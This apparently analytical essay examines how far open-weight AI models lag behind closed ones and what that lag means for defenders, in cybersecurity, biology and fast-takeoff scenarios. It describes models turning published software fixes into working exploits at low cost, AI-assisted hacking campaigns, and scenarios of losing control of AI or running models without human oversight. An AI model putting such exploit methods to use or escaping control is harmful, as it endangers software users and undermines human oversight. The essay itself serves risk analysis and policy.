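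The lag should be measured from when a closed model first reaches a level of capability, but outsiders usually learn about a model only when its developer announces it. Epoch AI can include a model in the ECI only if it has enough public benchmark results. Epoch AI warns that leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, so its estimate of the lag may be too low.

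Leaving out a restricted model can make the gap between open and closed models look smaller. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, but CAISI was able to test it. In CAISI's ExploitBench tests, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The gap was therefore 36 points with Mythos Preview and about 20 points without it. On CAISI's security puzzles, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview, so leaving Mythos Preview out would not have changed the gap.

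A model can also exist inside a company for months before any customer sees it. Kokotajlo estimates this delay at three to nine months. Adding that to Epoch AI's four months would give a true lag of seven to thirteen months. His range is a rough guess, and its upper end may be too high now that the leading developers release new models every few months.

Open-weight developers also hold models back, but the known delays are short. Moonshot, for example, held K3.1 Pro for twelve days. Even if other open-weight developers keep their models for a month or two while they finish testing, closed developers probably have the longer hidden lead, because they never release some of their models.

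For assessing misuse risk, the right date to measure the lag from depends on who could use the closed model. In April, a security company with access to Mythos Preview could start looking for flaws straight away, but a hospital without access gained little from it.

### Models that run on a home computer

Most estimates of the lag concern very large models like Kimi K3, which need a rack of expensive servers. Models that fit on a home computer are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that they trail the frontier's performance by a year or less.

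Epoch AI's May 2026 table suggests that this was still about right in early 2026. The hosted version of a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion weights scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the Qwen model was at least ten months behind. Its weights take up 17.5 gigabytes when rounded to half a byte each, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. The rounding might make the model slightly worse than the hosted version.

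The score gap is also much wider for small models. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights, scores 20 on Artificial Analysis's main index. Inkling 2 Mini, a new American model from Thinking Machines Lab, has the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65.

Someone acting alone is therefore likely to be about a year behind unless they can pay for servers or find a host that doesn't ask how they will use the model. Companies, governments and well-funded criminals can run the large models, so the shorter lag applies to them.

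### Whether the lag has changed since 2023

The lag was longest at the start. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. A few months later, the lag on that index had almost disappeared. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

Studies disagree about what has happened since. Epoch AI's first study estimated an average lag of 3.5 months (reported as three), with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and its second estimated four months. The difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI also changed its method between the two studies. The first averaged the lag over levels of capability and the second over days, which gives more weight to long periods without a new open-weight model.

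In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The pattern was the same on public and private benchmarks, which makes a fluke less likely. Raschka's figures, though, look more like a shrinking lag. He puts R1 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro 64 days behind. But Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December, so the trend depends on which models one picks.

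AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks had narrowed from 6–10 months, for models released between January and September 2025, to 4–7 months in mid-2026. This is probably the best evidence of a change in any one field, since AISI ran both sets of tests. Epoch AI's later figure of 6–7 months comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has widened again.

Running one set of benchmarks on every model since 2023 is unlikely to measure the lag much better. Cloutier and colleagues argue that this would be a mistake because each benchmark suits only the models of a particular period. Old tests are so easy for current models that they all get similar scores, and the models of 2023 would have scored close to zero on new tests.

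Since late 2024, the lag has mostly been between two and ten months, and the studies show no consistent trend. Mozilla's estimate also falls within this range. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives Mozilla's estimate as four months, and a later article from the same site gives it as three to six.

That later article suggests the lag could grow to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries and American developers are getting better at blocking distillation. Z.ai has reportedly already delayed some releases for lack of chips. These are good reasons to expect a longer lag, but nine months is a projection, and K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind on Raschka's index in November.

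All the measured lags are for capability levels that open-weight models have already reached. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and nobody can say how far behind it open-weight models are until one matches it.

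## What defenders can do with the lag

Defenders can prepare for a dangerous ability between its first appearance in a closed model and the time it becomes freely available. AISI calls this period "preparation time" for people who defend computer systems and have access to the best closed models. The measured lag is somewhere between two and ten months, so its value to defenders depends on how much they can finish in that time and how many of them can start preparing.

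### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls the window an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. She agrees that AI could help someone kill thousands or even millions of people, but thinks a permanent restriction would fail because any given ability gets cheaper every year. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster often runs on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

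She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. A permanent ban on AI that can help a novice attack a power grid would also become more intrusive and less effective over time.

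Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why abilities get cheaper. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. More people can therefore afford any fixed level of performance (the access effect), while anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model (the performance effect).

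Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends would divide the cost of a given ability by about 3.6 each year. An ability that cost $100 million at first would cost $28 million after one year and a little over $2 million after three. A company that still spent $100 million after a year would get a model that would have cost $356 million at the start. Language models may improve at a different rate, but the same two effects apply.

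Dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the models of the developers that spend the most, and reach everyone else later. Pilz and colleagues call the time in between a "critical period" for building defences, which ends immediately if a developer publishes the weights of a leading model.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open release, which she supports as long as nobody expects the delay to last forever. Researchers can also get better at predicting dangerous abilities, so that defenders can start preparing before any model has them.

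### Absolute and relative danger

Some dangers are absolute, meaning that they appear once a model passes a fixed level of ability, whatever models other people have. A lag only postpones these dangers. For example, if a model can guide an amateur through making a known virus, a better model at some company doesn't help the victims.

A relative danger depends on whether defenders have better tools than attackers. Suppose criminals use an open-weight model to write fraudulent messages, and a bank uses a closed model to detect them. As long as the bank's model stays far enough ahead, customers may be fairly safe even though the criminals' model improves every year. A steady lag can therefore protect people from a relative danger indefinitely, but against an absolute danger it gives them only a fixed amount of time, which is useful only if they prepare.

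Some people hope that better models will be enough to deal with most dangers. In Toner's examples, defenders would use a GPT-6-level model to stop GPT-5-level hacking, or the newest Claude to develop vaccines against viruses engineered with an older one. She expects this to help somewhat in some cases, but only as one part of the preparations. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein-prediction program might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

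A better model can also lose its advantage when further improvement makes little practical difference. A filter that already catches nearly every fraudulent message can't get much better, so a model a year older may do almost as well as the newest one. Even then, Pilz and colleagues note, the leading companies could run many more copies of their models than attackers could.

Hacking involves both kinds of danger. According to Z.ai's own figures in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on building exploits, while Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model about two months older, scored 78.0%. A security team with Mythos 5 therefore had a stronger tool than a criminal with GLM-5.3, at least for building exploits. But the two models scored almost the same on a test of finding flaws.

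Even a much stronger defensive tool doesn't protect a machine running old software that nobody updates. Any model that can exploit a known flaw in that software can break into the machine, however far the model lags behind the frontier.

### How much exposure a lag prevents

Suppose that a closed model gains a dangerous ability at month 0. Defenders start work d months later and need R months for their repairs, so they finish at month R + d. An open-weight model gains the same ability at month L, where L is the lag. The public is then exposed for

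R + d − L months, or zero if this is negative.

If R is 9 and d is 1, the defenders finish at month 10. A lag of 4 months leaves 6 months of exposure, and a lag of 12 or 24 months leaves none. Each extra month of lag prevents a month of exposure until the lag reaches 10 months. A longer lag has no added benefit against this ability.

Defenders can get the same benefit by starting earlier or working faster. If a good forecast let them begin 3 months before the closed model appeared, d would be −3, and a lag of 4 months would leave 2 months of exposure.

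Short lags are more useful than these totals suggest if defenders protect some systems before others. Suppose they work at a steady rate. With a lag of 4 months, they have done a third of the work when the open-weight model arrives, leaving two thirds of systems vulnerable. This share falls to zero over the next 6 months, so the total exposure is the same as if every system had been vulnerable for 2 months. With a lag of 7 months, a third of systems are vulnerable at first and the remaining work takes 3 months, so the total exposure is equivalent to half a month. The three extra months of lag cut total exposure by three quarters. In practice, the last repairs often take years, so some exposure remains even after a long lag.

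The formula also assumes that defenders can start while the model is still closed. A hospital without access might have to wait for the open-weight model. In that case d equals L, and the hospital is exposed for nine months however long the lag is. It benefits from the lag only if someone with access, such as its software supplier, does some of the work for it.

Some harms can't be repaired. A hospital can restore its computers after an attack, but it can't make stolen medical records secret again or bring back a patient who died because the systems were down. If a single attack could be catastrophic, halving the exposure is still worthwhile, but it leaves a substantial chance of disaster.

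### The Mythos Preview programme

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test of how defenders use a preparation window. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Mozilla got some of the best results from using AI to find and fix security flaws. It reported in *The zero-days are numbered* that an early version of Mythos Preview had helped it find 271 flaws, all of which it fixed in Firefox 150. An earlier project with Claude Opus 4.6 led to only 22 fixes. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

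Mozilla argues that this favours defenders in the long run. An attacker needs only one flaw, and can afford to have experts spend months looking for it. When people could find flaws that software couldn't, no browser maker could expect to find them all before attackers did. Mozilla has so far seen no kind of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview can't, so a browser maker might now find nearly all of them cheaply. The security writer Bruce Schneier agrees in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), provided that defenders can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

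Other software makers have found that difficult. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found, by the model's estimate, 6,202 serious flaws. Security specialists checked 1,752 of these by hand and confirmed that 1,094 were real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

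A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic said the number of fixes was also low because most of the 90 days maintainers usually have before a flaw becomes public were still left, and because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Companies that used another Claude model on their own code moved faster, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they didn't have to wait for outside volunteers.

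Schneier was less impressed this time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic argued that publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers. That may well be right, but withholding them also makes the claims hard to check.

More time brought few additional recorded fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records by November 9, with 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but marked only 15 more as fixed. More than 2,000 of the findings were duplicates or ones that Anthropic had withdrawn, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of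 34 published reports.

VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it is in a similar business to the programme it criticizes. Anthropic's records also seem to omit what partners fixed in their own software, since Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the recorded total. The figures are therefore better evidence about open-source projects than about the whole programme. They suggest that many of these projects have too few people, a shortage that a longer lag helps with only slowly.

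Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped its security operations for almost three weeks in September and October so that its volunteers could rest. It still disclosed a record number of flaws in September.

Large companies have been able to speed up much more. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November update, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Defenders can also remove much of the present danger by dealing first with the flaws that attackers are known to have used. Of about 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only around 200 were on the American government's list of these, although cheap AI may let attackers use a larger share of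 known flaws in future.

### Who had enough time

GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in the exploit test that Kumari described. It became freely available on August 28, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Defenders may have had somewhat longer to prepare for other kinds of attack, since the lag on Epoch AI's broader index is six to seven months.

Mozilla had access before the announcement and fixed its first 271 flaws within weeks. For those flaws, d was slightly below zero and R was small, so the lag was more than long enough. About 150 more organizations, including some in power, water and healthcare, were not invited to join until June 2, less than three months before GLM-5.3 came out. If they needed nine months for repairs, they would still be exposed for more than six months after its release.

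In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months of publication. One open-weight developer came close to Mythos on an important skill in under three months. A defender who planned around Anthropic's forecast would still have had much of the work left to do then.

Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need access to the best tools. By then, the programme had reached about 200 organizations. Many others benefit when those organizations fix widely used software, but these others still have to test and install the fixes, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes.

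Even suppliers can be slow to pass on a fix. In one case reported by Hackaday, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, fixed a serious flaw in mid-October. Ubuntu and Red Hat, which distribute Linux, still listed their versions as vulnerable on October 31.

Organizations without access to a closed model can still use the lag to prepare. Anthropic recommends two-factor authentication, safer default settings, and detailed logs, none of which depend on a particular fix arriving in time. Toner adds training for the companies that run power and water systems, and plans for recovering from a large attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as necessary alongside limits on what models can do. A hospital can begin most of this work without waiting for a supplier.

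### Attacks that start from a fix

A fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Software makers often publish corrected code before every user has installed the new version, and a capable model may be able to use that code to develop an attack. Mozilla usually keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update, as it explains in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. But because Firefox is open source, the corrected code is public.

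In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. At the end of October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that an open-weight model could do similar work. The researchers used GLM-5.3 to successfully attack all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, relying on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The computing cost about $1,000 per version.

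The whole Firefox project, including preparation and earlier trials, cost more than $100,000. A criminal starting from nothing might therefore need far more than $1,000 for a first attack. Ament and colleagues also spent about $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser without success. They do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

The study still shows a weakness in the exposure formula, which rests on the assumption that defenders can finish their repairs. Mozilla was among the quickest to use Mythos Preview and fixed hundreds of flaws, but its browser was vulnerable again in the autumn because Mozilla kept publishing fixes before users received them. Once open-weight models can turn a published fix into an exploit within days, a software maker always has to get fixes to users soon after publishing them. A longer lag would only have postponed this problem.

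Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Ament and colleagues consider even this too slow, since each of their attacks took less than two days. They suggest that software makers keep fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship. They also told Mozilla about a previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27.

Real attackers have started to work this way too. *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* (Hindustan Times) reports that in November Google found a system that used published fixes to attack websites with no human directing it. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign in which one person used an open-weight model to break into 395 organizations through two flaws that had been public for only a few days. Half of the victims were schools, and few schools can test and install an update that quickly. The article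 appeared in an investment firm's newsletter, but its figures come from GreyNoise, a company that tracks attacks.

### Why months matter less in biology

Software makers can write a fix in weeks and send it to millions of computers in a day. Defences against a disease usually take much longer. The first Covid vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but they still reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Producing enough for most of the world took far longer.

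Developing a drug that works against many unfamiliar viruses could easily take five years. If R is 60 months and d is 1, a lag of 4 months leaves 57 months of exposure, and a lag of 24 months still leaves 37. Each month of lag prevents a month of exposure, as it does for software, but no plausible lag comes close to preventing all of it. A better AI model might shorten the early research, but it can't do much to speed up clinical trials or manufacturing.

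Biology may also favour the attacker in ways that a better model can't overcome. Pilz and colleagues give biology as their main example of a field where spreading an ability could be unacceptable even if defenders have stronger models. An attacker knows which virus they are making and can begin at once, while doctors may have to wait for the first patients before they know what they are treating.

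Some biological defences are quicker to put in place. Toner suggests storing protective equipment, improving outbreak detection, and screening the customers and orders of companies that make DNA. She says she isn't an expert in the field and offers these only as examples. Pilz and colleagues also recommend controls on laboratory equipment, which could stop somebody from making a virus even if everyone knew how. A government could introduce some of these measures within a year or two, so an extra year of lag would help much more with them than with developing a new drug.

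Defenders can also start preparing before a model is clearly dangerous. In 2025, Toner thought the adaptation buffer for one biological danger had already begun, because OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In the summer of 2026, The Next Web reported SaferAI's finding that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two leading closed models on biology tasks, and that it refused none of the potentially dangerous tasks. Even if GLM-5.2 can give a novice real help, a government that acted on OpenAI's warning would have had more than a year to prepare, which is long enough to stockpile masks but probably not to develop a universal flu vaccine.

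## How the speed of AI progress changes the importance of the lag

A six-month lag gives defenders six months however fast AI is improving. But the faster AI improves, the larger the gap in capability between the best closed model and the best open-weight model at any given time. If progress became fast enough, a company with a lead of a few months could have systems far more capable than anything the public can download. What people expect of open and closed AI therefore depends heavily on how they picture takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI.

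### Slow and fast takeoff

A slow takeoff lasts years. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be very fast by past standards, since the economy now takes more than twenty years to double.

A fast takeoff lasts months or less. The usual explanation is that AI systems take over AI research and build better AI researchers, so each round of improvement takes less time than the last. Writers call this recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion.

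In a slow takeoff, followers have time to copy each advance. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months after OpenAI introduced o1, and in a slow takeoff the leaders would make little progress in that time. Rival companies and governments would have time to buy chips, hire researchers or pay for an open alternative. The leaders would still need income from customers, so they would keep selling new models, which followers could study and distil.

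In a fast takeoff, copying may not be quick enough. If the leader's next four big improvements take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and 3 weeks, it finishes all four in a little over 11 months. A follower six months behind on the same path won't have finished the first one by then. The lag is still six months, but it now amounts to more than three big improvements.

The leader might also stop selling its best models, because its chips would be more valuable for research than for serving customers. Followers would then have nothing new to learn from. There are already small signs of this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration finished training between July and October 2026, and that the company had not released them by early November. But it released Claude Fable 5.2 a few days later, so it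 may not be withholding all of its recent work.

### The arithmetic of a lag

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can do. It times people on a large set of tasks and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If this length doubles every T months and an open-weight model is L months behind, the best closed model can do tasks

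2^(L/T)

times as long.

| Doubling time (T) | 4-month lag | 12-month lag | 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| 4 months | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 1 month | 16 | 4,096 | About 17 million |

A doubling time of seven months is close to METR's long-run average, and four months is close to the recent pace. Nobody has measured a doubling time of one month, which is an assumed figure for a fast takeoff.

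The effect of a one-year lag depends on how quickly the length of the tasks that models can do doubles. If it doubles every seven months, an open-weight model that can do an afternoon of a person's work competes with a closed model that can do about a day and a half of it. If it doubles every month, the closed model can do about eight years of a person's work, and the open-weight model can hardly compete with it.

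The formula treats the lag as fixed when progress speeds up, which may be wrong. With a six-month lag, the leader's advantage grows from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 8 when the doubling time falls from four months to two. But if followers also use AI to work faster and halve their lag to three months, the advantage stays at 2.8.

Followers would probably speed up less than the leaders, because they have fewer chips and weaker AI assistants. They could still keep up if the important advances were cheap to copy. One LessWrong user gives the example of DeepScaleR, a very small model whose training in reasoning cost about $4,500. It became competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics, though it was terrible at everything else.

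### Why task length is a poor measure of power

The doubling time is more reliable than the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error of a plausible size could make the task lengths 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time too.

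Even an accurate ratio would be a poor measure of power, because much depends on which tasks only the closed model can do. AISI's simulated attack on a company network takes a human expert about 20 hours. If closed models can do 30-hour tasks and open-weight models can do 15-hour ones, a factor of two may determine whether criminals can carry out the attack. If the figures are 3,000 and 200 hours, the factor is 15, but both kinds of model can carry out the attack.

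Many of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, which makes them easier to train for. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Running a government or a large research programme takes a lot of this kind of judgment.

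In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the charts already exaggerate what AI can do. He compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier. He finds that models can handle only much shorter tasks in that work, and that the difference between forecasts and real work is growing. If he is right, a lag matters less in practice than the table suggests.

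Task length also doesn't measure how many copies of a model someone can run, so the formula gives the same result for a university and a large company with the same weights.

### Sutskever's email

OpenAI's founders were discussing openness and fast takeoff within a month of announcing the company. The blog Slate Star Codex published the essay *Should AI Be Open?* in December 2015. In a thread published by Internal Tech Emails, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, recommended the essay and asked for counter-arguments. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave his view of it on January 2, 2016.

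Sutskever considered a "hard takeoff", or fast takeoff, in which safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. He warned that publishing everything would then make it easy for an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI, which would take off (text reproduced in Willison, 2024). He thought that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". In his view, everyone should benefit from the finished AI, but OpenAI didn't have to share the science. He still favoured sharing everything in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because doing so helped with recruitment.

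OpenAI released the email in March 2024, when Elon Musk was suing it for abandoning its original mission. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024), the emails show that Musk had agreed to the idea.

Sutskever's argument depends on both of his assumptions. In a slow takeoff, other developers would have time to respond to the unsafe AI. If safe AI were just as easy to build, a careful developer could use the same published science without falling behind. The hardware requirement also matters a lot, because only a few companies and states have an overwhelming amount of hardware. His argument is therefore mainly a reason to hide research from powerful rivals, and has little bearing on ordinary people who download a model.

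### The exchange over AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, the best-known account of a fast takeoff. In their scenario, an American company automates its own research and soon has superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything. The company keeps going in one ending, "Race", and spends more time on safety in the other, "Slowdown".

A LessWrong post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models … Don't Include Open Source AI*, complained that the scenario mentions open source only once, in passing. The post also criticized Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which predicted that open models would fall much further behind as leading companies stopped publishing their methods. Measurements of the lag have shown no consistent trend since late 2024, so this hasn't happened so far.

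Kokotajlo replied in the comments that a year is already a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion "it is so long that it means irrelevance". A model a year behind would then be too weak to affect events.

The post's author objected that a model dangerous in 2027 would still be dangerous in 2028. In the scenario, a frontier system in February 2028 can plan how to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Such organisms would probably destroy the biosphere. With a lag of one year, anyone could download a model with the same ability by February 2029. The scenario's developers also worry about losing control of their 2027 models. A year later, some people would run equally capable open models with no safeguards, or deliberately let them act without human control.

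Kokotajlo, who said he wasn't confident in his answer, thought a minor developer might release the equivalent of a February 2027 model in 2028, though the obvious risks might delay it. By then, he expected, large numbers of superintelligences would be working in the economy and the military. With access to American intelligence data, they would probably discover terrorists building a biological weapon. They would also know how to stop mirror life, or at least protect people from the worst of it. When the post's author asked for research showing that being a year behind means being irrelevant, Kokotajlo said it depended on the speed of takeoff.

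The disagreement is largely about whether stronger systems can police weaker ones. Kokotajlo has to assume that superintelligences arrive before the dangerous open model, that they do what people want, and that governments let them watch almost everybody in the world, not just Americans. If nothing can stop mirror life once someone releases it, a better model helps only by preventing the release, so the superintelligences must also catch every attempt in time. Whoever controlled such a police force would also have enormous power.

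His critic has to assume that the open model arrives before this police force exists, or that the police fail. The critic also has to assume that somebody wants to use the model for mass murder and has the equipment to do it. One commenter in the thread doubts that many such people exist, but would be much more concerned on learning of, say, ten groups that would love to build a super-virus and lacked only the expertise.

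The public's exposure depends most on whether reliable AI policing arrives before open-weight models gain dangerous abilities. Suppose an open-weight model gains such an ability 12 months after a closed one. If reliable policing arrives 6 months after the closed model, the public is never exposed. If it arrives five years after, the public is exposed for four years. Kokotajlo's answer is therefore reasonable for a fast takeoff that goes well, but it gives little reassurance for a slow one.

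### How fast AI is improving now

The doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete has fallen. Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart, and says some abilities are still improving exponentially in the November 2026 update.

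On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight model is about six months behind. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on October 23, scores 162, a level GPT-5.5 Pro first exceeded on April 23. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 210 days, a six-month lead would let closed models do tasks 1.8 times as long as open models can. If it doubles every four months, they could do tasks 2.8 times as long. Closed models would have a real advantage in either case, but open models would be far from irrelevant.

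The strongest evidence that progress may speed up further comes from a METR study of Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four researchers studied the company for 11 weeks and found that its models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. At this pace, a six-month lag equals more than 11 months of progress at the old rate.

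METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but it didn't find AI improving itself without people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's finding that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting staff. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, yet overall progress only doubled. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and even a very productive researcher has to wait for experiments to run.

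OpenAI reports similar results in *Research acceleration*. It estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents were good at monitoring training runs (79%) but much worse at launching them (35%). OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

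Self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems keep speeding up their own development without researchers, had therefore not begun at either company by October 2026, but it may not be far off. METR found no serious bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, although it wasn't confident about this. It also saw some signs that AI would soon do more research by itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models to be low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

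METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check that evidence, and the same secrecy would make it harder for open-weight developers to copy whatever caused the acceleration.

Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress from here. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 AI will probably reach the point where a company would choose AI systems doing research alone over the best human team working without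 AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones reports that most people in AI safety still expect the extreme dangers in a few years, not a few months.

An open-weight model that is six months behind when AI takes over research could soon be very far behind if these forecasts for 2027 are right. If Naam is right about real work, followers should have time to catch up with each advance.

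### What happens to the lag if the leaders slow down

In September 2026, Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. Chinese developers showed no sign of slowing. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a Nikkei count of 16 models launched by ten of them that month, though the number of launches is a crude measure of progress. Most of China's leading companies publish the weights of their best models, so an American slowdown would mainly hold back closed models.

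Suppose the closed leaders pause for three months while open developers, six months behind, continue at the same speed. The score gap starts to shrink immediately, but the measured lag stays at six months at first because the open developers are still reaching levels that closed models passed before the pause. After the leaders resume, they reach each new level three months later than they would have, so the lag falls to three months once open developers get to those levels. If the leaders pause for more than six months, the open developers overtake them.

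Amodei accepts this limit. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, quotes his warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, unrestrained Chinese projects will pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian suspects that anxiety about China will make any lead seem too small.

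But open developers might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind another to avoid the wind. These companies distil American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy similar training data more cheaply. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies will gradually lose them.

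The effect depends on how the leaders slow down. If they train new models as usual but release them six months later, followers wait six months longer to learn from them. ChinaTalk therefore expects the true lead to hold steady or perhaps grow, although the public would see the closed models later. If the leaders instead limit their computing power or their use of AI in research, ChinaTalk expects them to lose some, but probably not all, of their lead.

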